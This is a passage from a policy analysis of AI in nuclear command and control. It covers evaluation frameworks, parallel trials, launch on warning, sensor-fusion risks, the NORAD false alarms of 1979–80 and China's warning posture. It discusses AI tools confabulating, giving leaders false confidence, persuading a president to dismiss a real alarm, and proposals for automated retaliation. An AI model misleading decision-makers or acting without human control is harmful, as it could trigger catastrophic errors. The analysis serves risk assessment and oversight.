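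| Early warning with new sensor networks | Tracks manoeuvring missiles and may reveal launch preparations | Errors from sparse training data | Mixed, and possibly seriously destabilising |
| Automated retaliatory launch | Makes retaliation more certain | Highest in NC3 | Destabilising; to be avoided |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Evade defences | High | Destabilising; to be banned for now |

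These ratings are expert judgements, unsupported by measured failure rates. They also cover early warning largely as one function, so they do not separate software that questions an alarm from software that confirms one, a distinction the intermediate view depends on.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. If he is right, refusing to let AI help confirm an attack would waste good evidence. But he gives no error rates, and even a small added risk may be too large if it could lead to a mistaken launch.

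### Deciding what may be deployed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common set of tests for AI in the US nuclear enterprise. AI for early warning and decision support would face stricter oversight than, for example, software that models how warheads age.

Evaluators would first measure how often a model confabulates, or confidently presents false content, on data similar to what it would receive in service. They would then observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to test for automation bias. Finally, specialists would attack the system with known methods, such as poisoning its training data. The confabulation test suits a language model that writes arguments for restraint, but a signature-comparison tool would need to be tested for how often it rejects real missiles.

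Several defence offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. The results would inform the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the defence and energy departments that approves trade-offs in nuclear modernisation. The memo sets no maximum error rate and does not specify who could veto a tool that failed, so it gives more guidance on collecting evidence than on making a decision.

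Approval would also have to restrict later uses. The Federation's 2026 report, which followed a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, recommends "explicit firebreaks" to prevent a support tool from being used for a riskier function without new review, testing and authorisation. It lists maintenance and anomaly detection among the uses to try first. There is pressure to give such tools a larger role. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, urged Congress to accept a human on the loop instead of in the loop for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster.

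### Trial operation in parallel

A parallel trial, which engineers often call shadow mode, could test a checking tool without letting it influence a real alarm. The model receives a copy of the live data and records a verdict, a reason and the time for each event. The crew works as before and does not see the verdicts. Once investigators have established what caused each event, reviewers compare the model's record with the crew's.

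Such a trial can measure how often the model dismisses real launches, because missile tests and space launches supply known cases. It can also measure how quickly the model responds, how often it fails to give an answer, and whether its accuracy declines as sensors or foreign missiles change. But measuring a low error rate takes many cases. If the model dismissed none of 300 real launches, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 launches without an error.

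Serious false alarms are rarer still. A two-year trial would include only one or two threat assessment conferences at the 1977–83 rate. At the 1983 rate, there would also be about 500 lower-grade conferences on possible threats, though most of these would probably be easier to explain.

The trial would include no real attack, and single test launches are a poor substitute for hundreds of missiles at once. Engineers could add simulated attacks to the model's copy of the data, provided that no simulated data could reach the live system. The trial also cannot show how a crew would react to the model's verdicts, because the crew would not see them. Measuring that requires separate simulator exercises, such as those with tired operators that the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

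### If the tool dismisses a real attack

An AI tool used only to check alarms will sometimes flag a real attack as a false alarm. With the invented figures above, it would do this for one attack in twenty. If its flags automatically cancelled alarms, a warning system that detected 99% of attacks would report only about 94%. Leaving the alarm on the display avoids this loss, but a frightened president with a few minutes to decide might want to believe that nothing was happening, and so dismiss a real alarm.

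An adversary could exploit that hope. Many past false alarms are public knowledge, so a planner could design an attack to resemble one, even without deceiving the sensors. If the tool classified a launch of five missiles as a probable error, an attacker could start by launching five. Even a few minutes' delay could use up all the time available before a submarine-launched missile landed.

The reply is that retaliation need not depend on those minutes. Hruby and Miller describe a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, called "decide under attack". While missiles were thought to be in flight, the president would give orders for what military forces should do if nuclear explosions began and the president died. Forces would carry out those orders only after several explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and no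 retaliation.

A conditional order would greatly reduce the harm from wrongly dismissing an alarm, but the president would still have to take the alarm seriously enough to give the order. The plan could fail if an AI adviser persuaded the president to do nothing. The president should therefore give the conditional order even when the alarm is probably false, since it does little harm if no attack follows. Doubts based on the tool's output should delay only irreversible steps, not steps such as sending up bombers, which can be recalled.

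The reply fails for a country whose nuclear forces might not survive the first strike. Hruby and Miller note that a leader with a small or poorly protected arsenal may have to choose between using the weapons and losing them. China and North Korea rely on mobile missiles to survive an attack, and better sensors combined with AI could make those missiles easier to find. If such a country dismissed a real attack as a false alarm, it could lose its ability to retaliate. The United States could also lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but its submarines at sea could retaliate later as long as they remain hidden.

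It also fails if the attack kills the leader or cuts communications before anyone with authority has given an order. The Soviet Union prepared for that possibility with Perimeter, a semi-automated system deployed in 1986. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.

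## The case for keeping AI out and for ending launch on warning

The third main view is that governments should keep learned models out of the warning chain and stop relying on launch on warning. Its supporters argue that learned models can give leaders false confidence in the information they see, and that the danger comes mainly from having to decide within minutes. People can hold either position without the other. William Perry and Bruce Blair, for example, two of the best-known opponents of launch on warning, based their case on the failures of ordinary computers and on hurried human decisions.

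### False confidence

The argument about false confidence owes most to Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he thinks governments can fairly easily forbid AI to order a launch. He worries more about models that shape what leaders believe before they decide. Suppose one model flags unusual activity at a missile base, a second includes the flag in a summary of intelligence reports, and a third ranks threats using the summaries. A doubtful reading of one image could then reach a commander as a firm conclusion. Shanahan calls such effects cascading and adds that decision-makers may not know AI contributed at all.

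An officer who does know may still be unable to challenge the result. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the reasoning of a neural network, a common kind of learned model, is hard to reconstruct. If the network wrongly reports an attack, the operators may have neither the time nor the information to show that it is wrong.

Neither Shanahan nor Messmer wants to keep AI out entirely. Shanahan writes that "the goal is not to halt AI adoption", though he allows that further study might justify banning some uses outright. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time. Published calls for complete exclusion seem to be rare, so the strongest case for it has to be built from the premises of people who stop short of it. Nobody can test a model on a real nuclear attack or examine its reasoning in the minutes available, and one mistake could start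 a nuclear war. Whoever wants to add the model therefore bears the burden of proof, and cannot meet it. Shanahan comes close to this argument when he writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. A complete ban would also be easier to enforce than a partial one, because an inspector can more easily tell whether a system contains a learned model than whether officers rely on it too much.

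However, a ban limited to NC3 would not address most of what worries Shanahan. He calls AI's indirect influence, through intelligence tools and other systems outside NC3, "all but certain". A ban on every model that might influence a nuclear decision would cover much of military intelligence, and no government seems likely to accept that. Shanahan proposes a more modest rule that would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

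Some former officials oppose excluding AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because AI would greatly improve detection and early warning. He would bar AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a fair objection to a ban that ignores the benefits, but it does not address the point about false confidence, because a president who keeps the final decision can still base it on a bad assessment.

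People also disagree about whether NC3 systems already use AI. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. A few months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, described AI as already present in early warning and signal processing. The two probably define AI differently, because the workshop counted rule-based programs as "classic AI". A ban that included those programs would remove software the warning system has used for decades, so only a ban on learned models is plausible.

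Advocates of AI often promise leaders more time to decide, but the workshop's summary notes that governments can create that time in other ways, including by changing nuclear doctrine. The participants knew of no agreed US method for comparing AI with these alternatives.

### The pressure to decide in minutes

Perry, who later became US defence secretary, was a senior Pentagon official when a watch officer telephoned him at three in the morning. The officer's computers had shown 200 missiles on their way from the Soviet Union. He had called the White House before concluding that the computers were wrong, and he then called Perry for help finding the fault. Perry recalled the incident in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How a US defense secretary came to support the abolition*. He came to believe that the United States should scrap its land-based missiles. In 2017 he and James Cartwright,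 a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, wrote that the greatest danger was "not a Russian bolt but a US blunder". *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (Wright, Hartung and Gronlund, 2020), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes them in making the same case.

Blair served as a launch officer in an underground missile bunker in Montana, where he and his crewmate practised until they could fire within one or two minutes of an order. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) estimates that a president would have about six minutes to decide after a one-minute briefing. He thought this schedule left hardly any room for judgement at any level. In what he considered the two most frightening false alarms, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three allowed, and their superiors dismissed them on the spot. If his account is right, enforcing the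 deadline punished crews for the extra checking that a doubtful alarm calls for.

Blair's second concern was a hasty response to a real attack. A retired general told him that, during an exercise, President Carter once angrily ordered a massive counterattack in response to a limited Soviet strike. In a real war, that order would have invited the Soviet Union to fire the missiles it had held back, including at American cities.

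Defenders of the present arrangements can point out that no false alarm has led to a launch. But each incident may show either that the checks work or that luck has held so far, a problem the political scientist Scott Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls" in a phrase cited by a Hudson Institute paper. If the yearly risk had been constant, about 55 years without a mistaken launch would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above roughly 5% a year. Few people on either side think the risk is that high, so the record provides little evidence about the lower range they disagree over.

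Wright and colleagues would first take the land-based missiles off alert, using a safety switch that already exists in each silo. They would then remove launch on warning from US war plans, so that nobody could put the missiles back on alert for that purpose during a crisis. Finally, they would design a decision process that did not have to fit within a missile's 30-minute flight. The Canadian Pugwash Group proposes a simpler rule, "no launch before detonation", under which a country waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates. A country following this rule would not retaliate over a false warning caused by a reflection or a faulty chip, because no explosion would follow.

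### How sure a president would have to be

The earlier test for acting on an alarm can be written as a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the warning is real, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of launching on a false alarm, and $C_{\text{wait}}$ the cost of waiting when the attack is real. Launching has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and waiting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{wait}}$. Launching is the better choice only if waiting would cost more, which means that

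$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{wait}}}$$

If launching on a false alarm would do 99 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the president should be more than 99% sure of an attack before launching. How sure the president can be depends on the base rate of attacks as well as the sensors. In the invented example from the first section, an alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by 9,900. The last column of the table below shows how likely an attack would have to be in a given hour, before the alarm, for one such alarm to justify a launch.

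| $C_{\text{false}}$ as a multiple of $C_{\text{wait}}$ | Required probability that the warning is real | Required chance of attack in that hour, before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 9 | 90% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 99 | 99% | About 1 in 100 |
| 999 | 99.9% | About 1 in 11 |

A president who thought a mistaken launch 99 times worse than waiting would therefore already have to believe there was a 1% chance of attack in that hour. Confirmation by an independent sensor would lower this 1% figure, but not the probability of attack required for a launch.

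$C_{\text{wait}}$ covers only the extra harm from waiting. It excludes damage from the incoming warheads, which would land whether or not the president fired back. It could be negative. If the attack was limited and a rushed response would bring on a full-scale attack, as in Carter's exercise, waiting would be better even if the president were certain the warning was real.

Survivable submarines reduce $C_{\text{wait}}$ because the president can still retaliate after losing the land-based missiles. In 2020, Wright and colleagues counted 400 of these missiles and about 900 warheads on submarines. Two of the 14 submarines were in port for overhaul at any time, and 8 to 10 were usually hidden at sea. If the warheads were spread evenly over the 12 working submarines, about 600 to 750 would have been out of an attacker's reach. The submarines' missiles were also more accurate than the land-based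 ones. The United States could therefore have inflicted enormous damage on Russia even after an attack that destroyed every silo.

Waiting might also mean giving up fewer useful targets than it seems. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* reports that in 1979 Colonel Odom, who took the early-morning call about a supposed launch off Oregon, argued that American missiles fired on warning would hit "empty Soviet silos". He wanted the defence secretary to withdraw the option of launching on warning. His point is weaker if the attacker keeps many missiles in reserve, as Blair expected Russia to do.

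### What waiting could lose

The most serious objection concerns command posts, and much of the evidence for it comes from Blair himself. Submarines can survive for months, but he expected the network that sends them orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. $C_{\text{wait}}$ would then be much higher than one would estimate from the number of surviving warheads, since the submarines might never receive an order. Wright and colleagues are more confident and write that the Pentagon designed its command systems to survive a large Russian attack. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

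Blair concluded that the United States should build a command system that can survive an attack, and that launch on warning is a poor substitute. Ballistic missiles from nearby submarines leave the least time to launch, and submarine-launched cruise missiles might arrive with no warning. Launch on warning therefore works least well against the kind of attack most likely to kill the president. Until the command system improves, though, a country that plans not to launch on warning may have to let military commanders order retaliation if the president dies. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders such authority, and President Clinton withdrew it in the early 1990s. Restoring it would create the risk that an officer launches when the president would not have wanted it.

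Supporters of land-based missiles also say that the missiles act as a "sponge", forcing Russia to use hundreds of warheads on silos, and as a tripwire, since so large an attack would certainly provoke retaliation. Wright and colleagues answer, it seems correctly, that both effects would remain with the missiles off alert, because Russia would still have to destroy them to stop the United States from using them later.

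Wright and colleagues are less convincing about a third benefit, that the missiles are a hedge in case submarines become easier to find. Shanahan warns that AI could help an adversary locate submarines, which would raise $C_{\text{wait}}$. Wright and colleagues reply that the United States could then put its land-based missiles back on alert, but they also warn that doing so in a crisis would be particularly risky. Their reply works if the United States discovers the problem slowly in peacetime, but not if it learns during a confrontation that Russia can track its submarines.

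The threshold applies only after an alarm has sounded, but the option to launch on warning might also deter some attacks. In a 2019 report that Blair criticises, a Pentagon think tank argued that the chance of a rushed president overreacting was an advantage, since Russia could not then count on controlling the escalation. Suppose that a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be equally disastrous, and that keeping the option adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year. The option would be worth keeping only if it reduced the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 10,000, beyond what the submarines already achieve. Nobody has measured either number. But 400 more warheads would be unlikely to deter an attacker already willing to face hundreds from submarines, so the extra deterrence is probably small as long as the submarines and their communications are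 secure.

If waiting would leave a state with few survivable forces unable to retaliate, its leaders might judge $C_{\text{wait}}$ to be as high as $C_{\text{false}}$, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate may help to explain China's move towards an early warning counterstrike posture. It also makes a false alarm more dangerous in such a state, especially if its warning system is new or sparse.

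### Current US and Russian policy

The United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, and it has kept the option since. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to rely on it less but keep it available, and Blair reported in 2020 that this guidance was still in force. The option applies to today's Minuteman III missiles and is due to carry over to their replacement, the Sentinel. Wright and colleagues call the official term, "launch under attack", misleading, because the United States could not be certain of a nuclear attack until it detected explosions.

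The Pentagon is revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, said he worried more about a regional war escalating than about a surprise mass attack on the United States (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*). The review is also expected to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), which relies on NBC News reporting. Both positions would weaken the case for launching quickly. It is unclear whether the new guidance will change launch on warning.

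Russia keeps a similar option. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union followed the United States in preparing to launch on indications from satellites and radars. Russia's published deterrence policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. That wording permits launch on warning without committing the president to it. In 2015 a group of retired American and Russian generals called on their governments to give up launch on warning, according to Common Dreams (2015), but neither has done so.

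### Automating the response

A few strategists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response leaders had chosen in advance. Blair agreed that the time was shrinking. He noted that officials had alerted Presidents George W. Bush and Obama several times to missiles whose manoeuvres made their targets hard to predict. But he thought the shrinking time made launch on warning less workable and gave leaders another reason to abandon it.

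The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual precedent, although it worked differently. Blair writes that Soviet leaders, unlike American presidents, refused to give officers advance authority to launch, because their political culture demanded central control. They built deep bunkers and Perimeter instead. He describes Perimeter as automating retaliation, but in Hruby and Miller's account duty officers would still have had to act. It also waited for nuclear explosions, so a false missile warning alone could not have triggered it. Perimeter could have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths had less reason to hurry. The danger was that a fault, or a nuclear accident combined with a loss of communications, might look like a successful attack.

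An automated system that fired before any explosion would lose that protection. Its designers would have to program in a launch threshold and an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody can measure. Given the invented alarm from the first section and the 99% threshold, the system would launch if the assumed chance of attack were 1 in 100 an hour, but not if it were 1 in 10,000. Someone would have to update that estimate as a crisis developed, so whether the system fired would depend on the quality of that political judgement.

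Automation would also fail in the scenario its supporters use to justify it. If a stealthy cruise missile reaches Washington undetected, faster software has nothing to respond to. If the system waits for the explosion, it no longer needs to act within minutes, and surviving officers could make the decision. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also worried that a country might assume the worst in a crisis if it believed its adversary had connected launch orders to early warning.

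Most of the major nuclear powers have disavowed the idea. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. China joined the United States in a simpler statement in 2024. None of these promises is legally binding, and Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not made one. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's discussion, Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

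## Does combining sensors reduce false alarms?

A second sensor can make an alarm much more believable, provided that the two sensors don't tend to raise false alarms at the same time. In the invented example from the first section, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million per hour, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours. With only one such sensor, about 0.1% of alarms are real.

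Suppose officers believe an alarm only when an infrared satellite and a radar both raise one within the same hour. If the two sensors' errors are independent, false joint alarms occur once in 100 million hours, or about every 11,400 years. The chance that a joint alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{both}) = \frac{0.99^2 \times 10^{-7}}{0.99^2 \times 10^{-7} + (10^{-4})^2} \approx 0.91$$

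The pair would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%, which is a small price for so large a gain.

Now suppose that one false alarm in ten has a common cause that triggers both sensors. False joint alarms then occur once in 100,000 hours, or about every eleven years, and the result is very different:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{both}) \approx \frac{0.99^2 \times 10^{-7}}{0.99^2 \times 10^{-7} + 10^{-5}} \approx 0.01$$

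A second sensor's report multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900 if its errors are independent of the first's. If a shared cause makes the second sensor give a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where the first does, its report multiplies the odds by only about ten. In a crisis that raised the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour, an alarm from both of these linked sensors would be real about 91% of the time. A president who thinks a mistaken launch is 99 times as harmful as waiting should require a probability of 99%, so 91% would still be too low.

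A peacetime alarm on both channels is more likely to be real than false only if fewer than about one in 1,100 false alarms has a cause that affects both channels. At one false alarm every fourteen months, observing 1,100 would take more than a thousand years, so nobody can establish that the channels are independent by counting false alarms. Engineers have to judge independence from the design, by examining what the two channels share.

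Infrared satellites and radars share few physical weaknesses. But both will correctly detect a rocket that is not part of an attack, as with the Soviet exercise of March 1980. Their data may also pass through the same computers before reaching decision-makers.

### Combining measurements, tracks or verdicts

How much the channels share depends partly on where the software combines them. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to and Implications for Nuclear Security* (Evans, 2024), a Sandia National Laboratories presentation on guarding nuclear facilities, describes a fusion system as a sequence in which sensors produce data, processors extract features from the data, and algorithms turn the features into labels. Engineers can combine the sensors' outputs early or late in that sequence.

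Merging the raw measurements gives the greatest sensitivity. Suppose a dim missile raises the average reading on each of two sensors from 0 to 3, and random noise on each has a standard deviation of 1. Adding the readings raises the missile's average to 6, but raises the standard deviation of the noise only to about 1.4, because the noise on one sensor often partly cancels the noise on the other. The table compares three arrangements, each set so that about 0.1% of background readings cause a false alert.

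| Arrangement | Condition for an alert | Dim missiles detected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Reading above 3 | 50% |
| Two separate verdicts | Both readings above 1.8 | 79% |
| Raw readings added | Total above 4.2 | 89% |

Adding the two sensors' readings detects ten more dim missiles in every hundred than judging each reading separately and comparing the results. However, a faulty sensor that read 5 would trigger an alert on its own, even if the other sensor read 0. Judging the readings separately would prevent that alert, because the second sensor detected nothing. An officer who saw only the total of 5 could not tell whether both sensors had detected something or one had malfunctioned.

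Adding readings together also works best for sensors of the same kind, such as two infrared satellites. Heat signals and radar echoes are so different that software usually has to turn them into tracks or verdicts before it can compare them.

In track fusion, each sensor's software builds its own track, and a central program joins the tracks that agree in time and position. Two satellites viewing a missile from different angles can locate it more accurately than either could alone. The method loses faint signals that never formed a track, but it preserves provenance if each joined track lists the sensors that contributed to it.

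The characteristic error of combining sensors is to match data from different targets. On 5 March 1980, engineers were testing a new coastal radar that was not yet in service. According to memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. Staff recognised the error at once, helped by a general who was monitoring the test. The track might have taken longer to explain if nobody had known that the radar was being tested.

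Combining verdicts keeps the clearest record, because each sensor type has to produce its own verdict before anyone compares them. It also discards the most information, because a verdict of "no missile" does not show how close the reading was to the threshold.

### Written rules and learned fusion

Engineers can write the rule that combines the sensors' readings, or a model can learn it from training data. Evans gives the example of detecting a radioactive shipment with a camera and a radiation detector. In the hand-written version, the system reports a shipment only if the camera shows an object and the detector finds radiation. In the learned version, a model finds more complex relationships between features from both instruments and produces one decision with an estimate of its uncertainty.

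Dual phenomenology is a hand-written rule of the same form. Anyone can read it and confirm that a detection by only one type of sensor will never satisfy it. But the rule is crude. It treats a radar signal just below the detection threshold the same as no signal, and it makes no allowance for a radar that is out of service. A learned model could account for both.

However, a trained model may not require signals from both types of sensor. If satellite reports were nearly always correct in the training data, the model might give them so much weight that a strong satellite signal produced a high score without any radar track. Engineers could test for this by giving the model a strong signal from one sensor and none from the other, but they would have to test many combinations of signals and repeat the tests after every retraining. Evans lists verification, validation, maintenance and security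 among the added challenges of fusion.

### Test data on live screens in November 1979

NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show what can go wrong when one set of computers combines the reports for everyone else. On 9 November 1979, the command's displays showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles apparently on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A later National Security Archive posting gives the total number of missiles on the screens as 1,400, which may include land-based missiles.

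The missiles came from a test of new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st MSG*, planners had intended to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* recounts that the simulated data instead went to the operational side for three minutes. NORAD's computers then automatically sent the false attack data to the other command posts, as they were designed to do in a real attack.

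Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Investigators spent four months on the problem and could not reproduce the exact failure. In a letter held by the Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies in under a minute because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine missiles. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference dismissed the apparent attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes, probably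 because it counts until NORAD formally stated its confidence that no attack was under way.

Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without Carter aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same account. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but his report is probably the better evidence because it was confidential and reached Carter within two weeks of the event.

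NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer but was refused the money. After the false alarm, the Air Force built an off-site test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Until the facility opened, Brown relied on a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. He told Carter that this rule had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data appeared in the live system on two consecutive days, once because of the mismatched radar target and once because of the operator's error in Australia.

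### A faulty chip in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When he telephoned NORAD, staff there had no sign of any launch.

The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. The display then showed land-based missiles as well, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones. In the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) notes that large counts such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly, and that different command posts saw different numbers at different times.

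Hart and Goldwater found that the officers rejected the data within minutes because no sensor had reported a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts' displays did not match. A White House copy of the official fact sheet, held at the National Security Archive, confirms that sensors connected directly to the command posts showed no hostile activity.

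The alarm still caused the president's airborne command post to taxi into position for take-off before stopping. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered protective steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

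NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO counts this as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, states that officers contained it at a lower level. NORAD's annual count also fits this lower level.

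Investigators traced both alarms to a failing 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent these posts test messages to check that its lines were open. The test messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own analysis was correct throughout, but its staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

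The chip was probably the cause, but this is not certain. A contractor's analysis identified it as the source of the failure, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

Most of the repairs made it easier to trace a message or to check it by another route:

- New software followed each message through its preparation and compared what went out with what had come in.
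- A display at NORAD showed what the other command posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander had to release all outgoing warnings.
- Messages for testing the lines no longer looked like attack warnings, and an alarm sounded at NORAD if a real warning went out.
- Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, now had under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors first.

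Immediately after the first June alarm, the command posts had also set up a permanent secure telephone line so that people could override false computer reports. The new instruction for the duty officer can delay bomber crews, who need every minute if a submarine really has launched missiles close to the coast.

### Errors that arise after the sensors

During the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars worked properly. The errors arose where computers processed, combined or transmitted the data, so adding more sensors to the same computers would not have prevented the alarms. An officer who saw only NORAD's processed picture could mistake a fault in the shared equipment for an attack that several sensors had confirmed.

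The record also suggests that the invented figure of one in ten for false alarms with a common cause may be too low for a centralised system. Shared equipment caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Four cases are too few for a reliable proportion. But NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, although nobody had kept a record of these failures before June 1980.

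Officers corrected the shared errors because they could still separate the sources. This was also useful in an earlier false alarm, on 21 June 1978, when a threat assessment conference met for seven minutes before NORAD found a computer error in a single radar system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explained that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. In a real attack, the satellites and the more distant radars would normally have reported first. An officer who saw only a fused score could not have reasoned this way, because the score would not have shown which radar had raised the alarm.

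Brown thought these incidents vindicated a design that let people override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, but Bowsher, the head of the audit office, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that the 1979 false alarm could have been worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The direct satellite feed, which settled the matter in 1979, would then have shown real launches while the screens showed an attack. The feed might have seemed to confirm the alarm, at least until someone compared the launch points and the number of launches.

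The repairs dealt with known faults, but five years after the chip failed, Bowsher testified that "false events have not stopped" and that NORAD was still working on the problem. By then, NORAD had added backup systems that could bypass the main computers, although they could do less. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alert measures. Public records do not show how many of these later failures came from the sensors and how many from the equipment behind them.

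### Fused verdicts in China's warning system

China is building a warning system at a time when software can combine sensors much more thoroughly than NORAD's could in 1980. The Pentagon believes China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning.

The assessment appears in the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). According to a summary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US research institute, China has probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into silos, very likely to support this posture. In December 2024, China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, as a counterstrike would require. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming long-range missile within 90 seconds. The Pentagon estimates that an alert can reach a command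 centre within three to four minutes, and that large ground radars can help corroborate it.

China therefore has the two sensor types that dual phenomenology needs. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China requires both to agree. Their article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington examines Chinese military textbooks and technical papers. In one paper, researchers linked to a missile test site in Xinjiang tried to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data from several sensors. Papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models to combine measurements from different sensors into a single output.

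Richter and Tom argue that combining sensor data into a single verdict can make it harder to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor. A commander with minutes to decide might then accept one high-confidence verdict instead of waiting for two physically different systems to agree. This would be most tempting early in an attack, when satellites have detected the launch but radar cannot yet confirm it.

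They also cite evidence that China gives priority to speed. China's 2020 textbook on military strategy treats rapid response as essential and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that authors worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a Chinese publication praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

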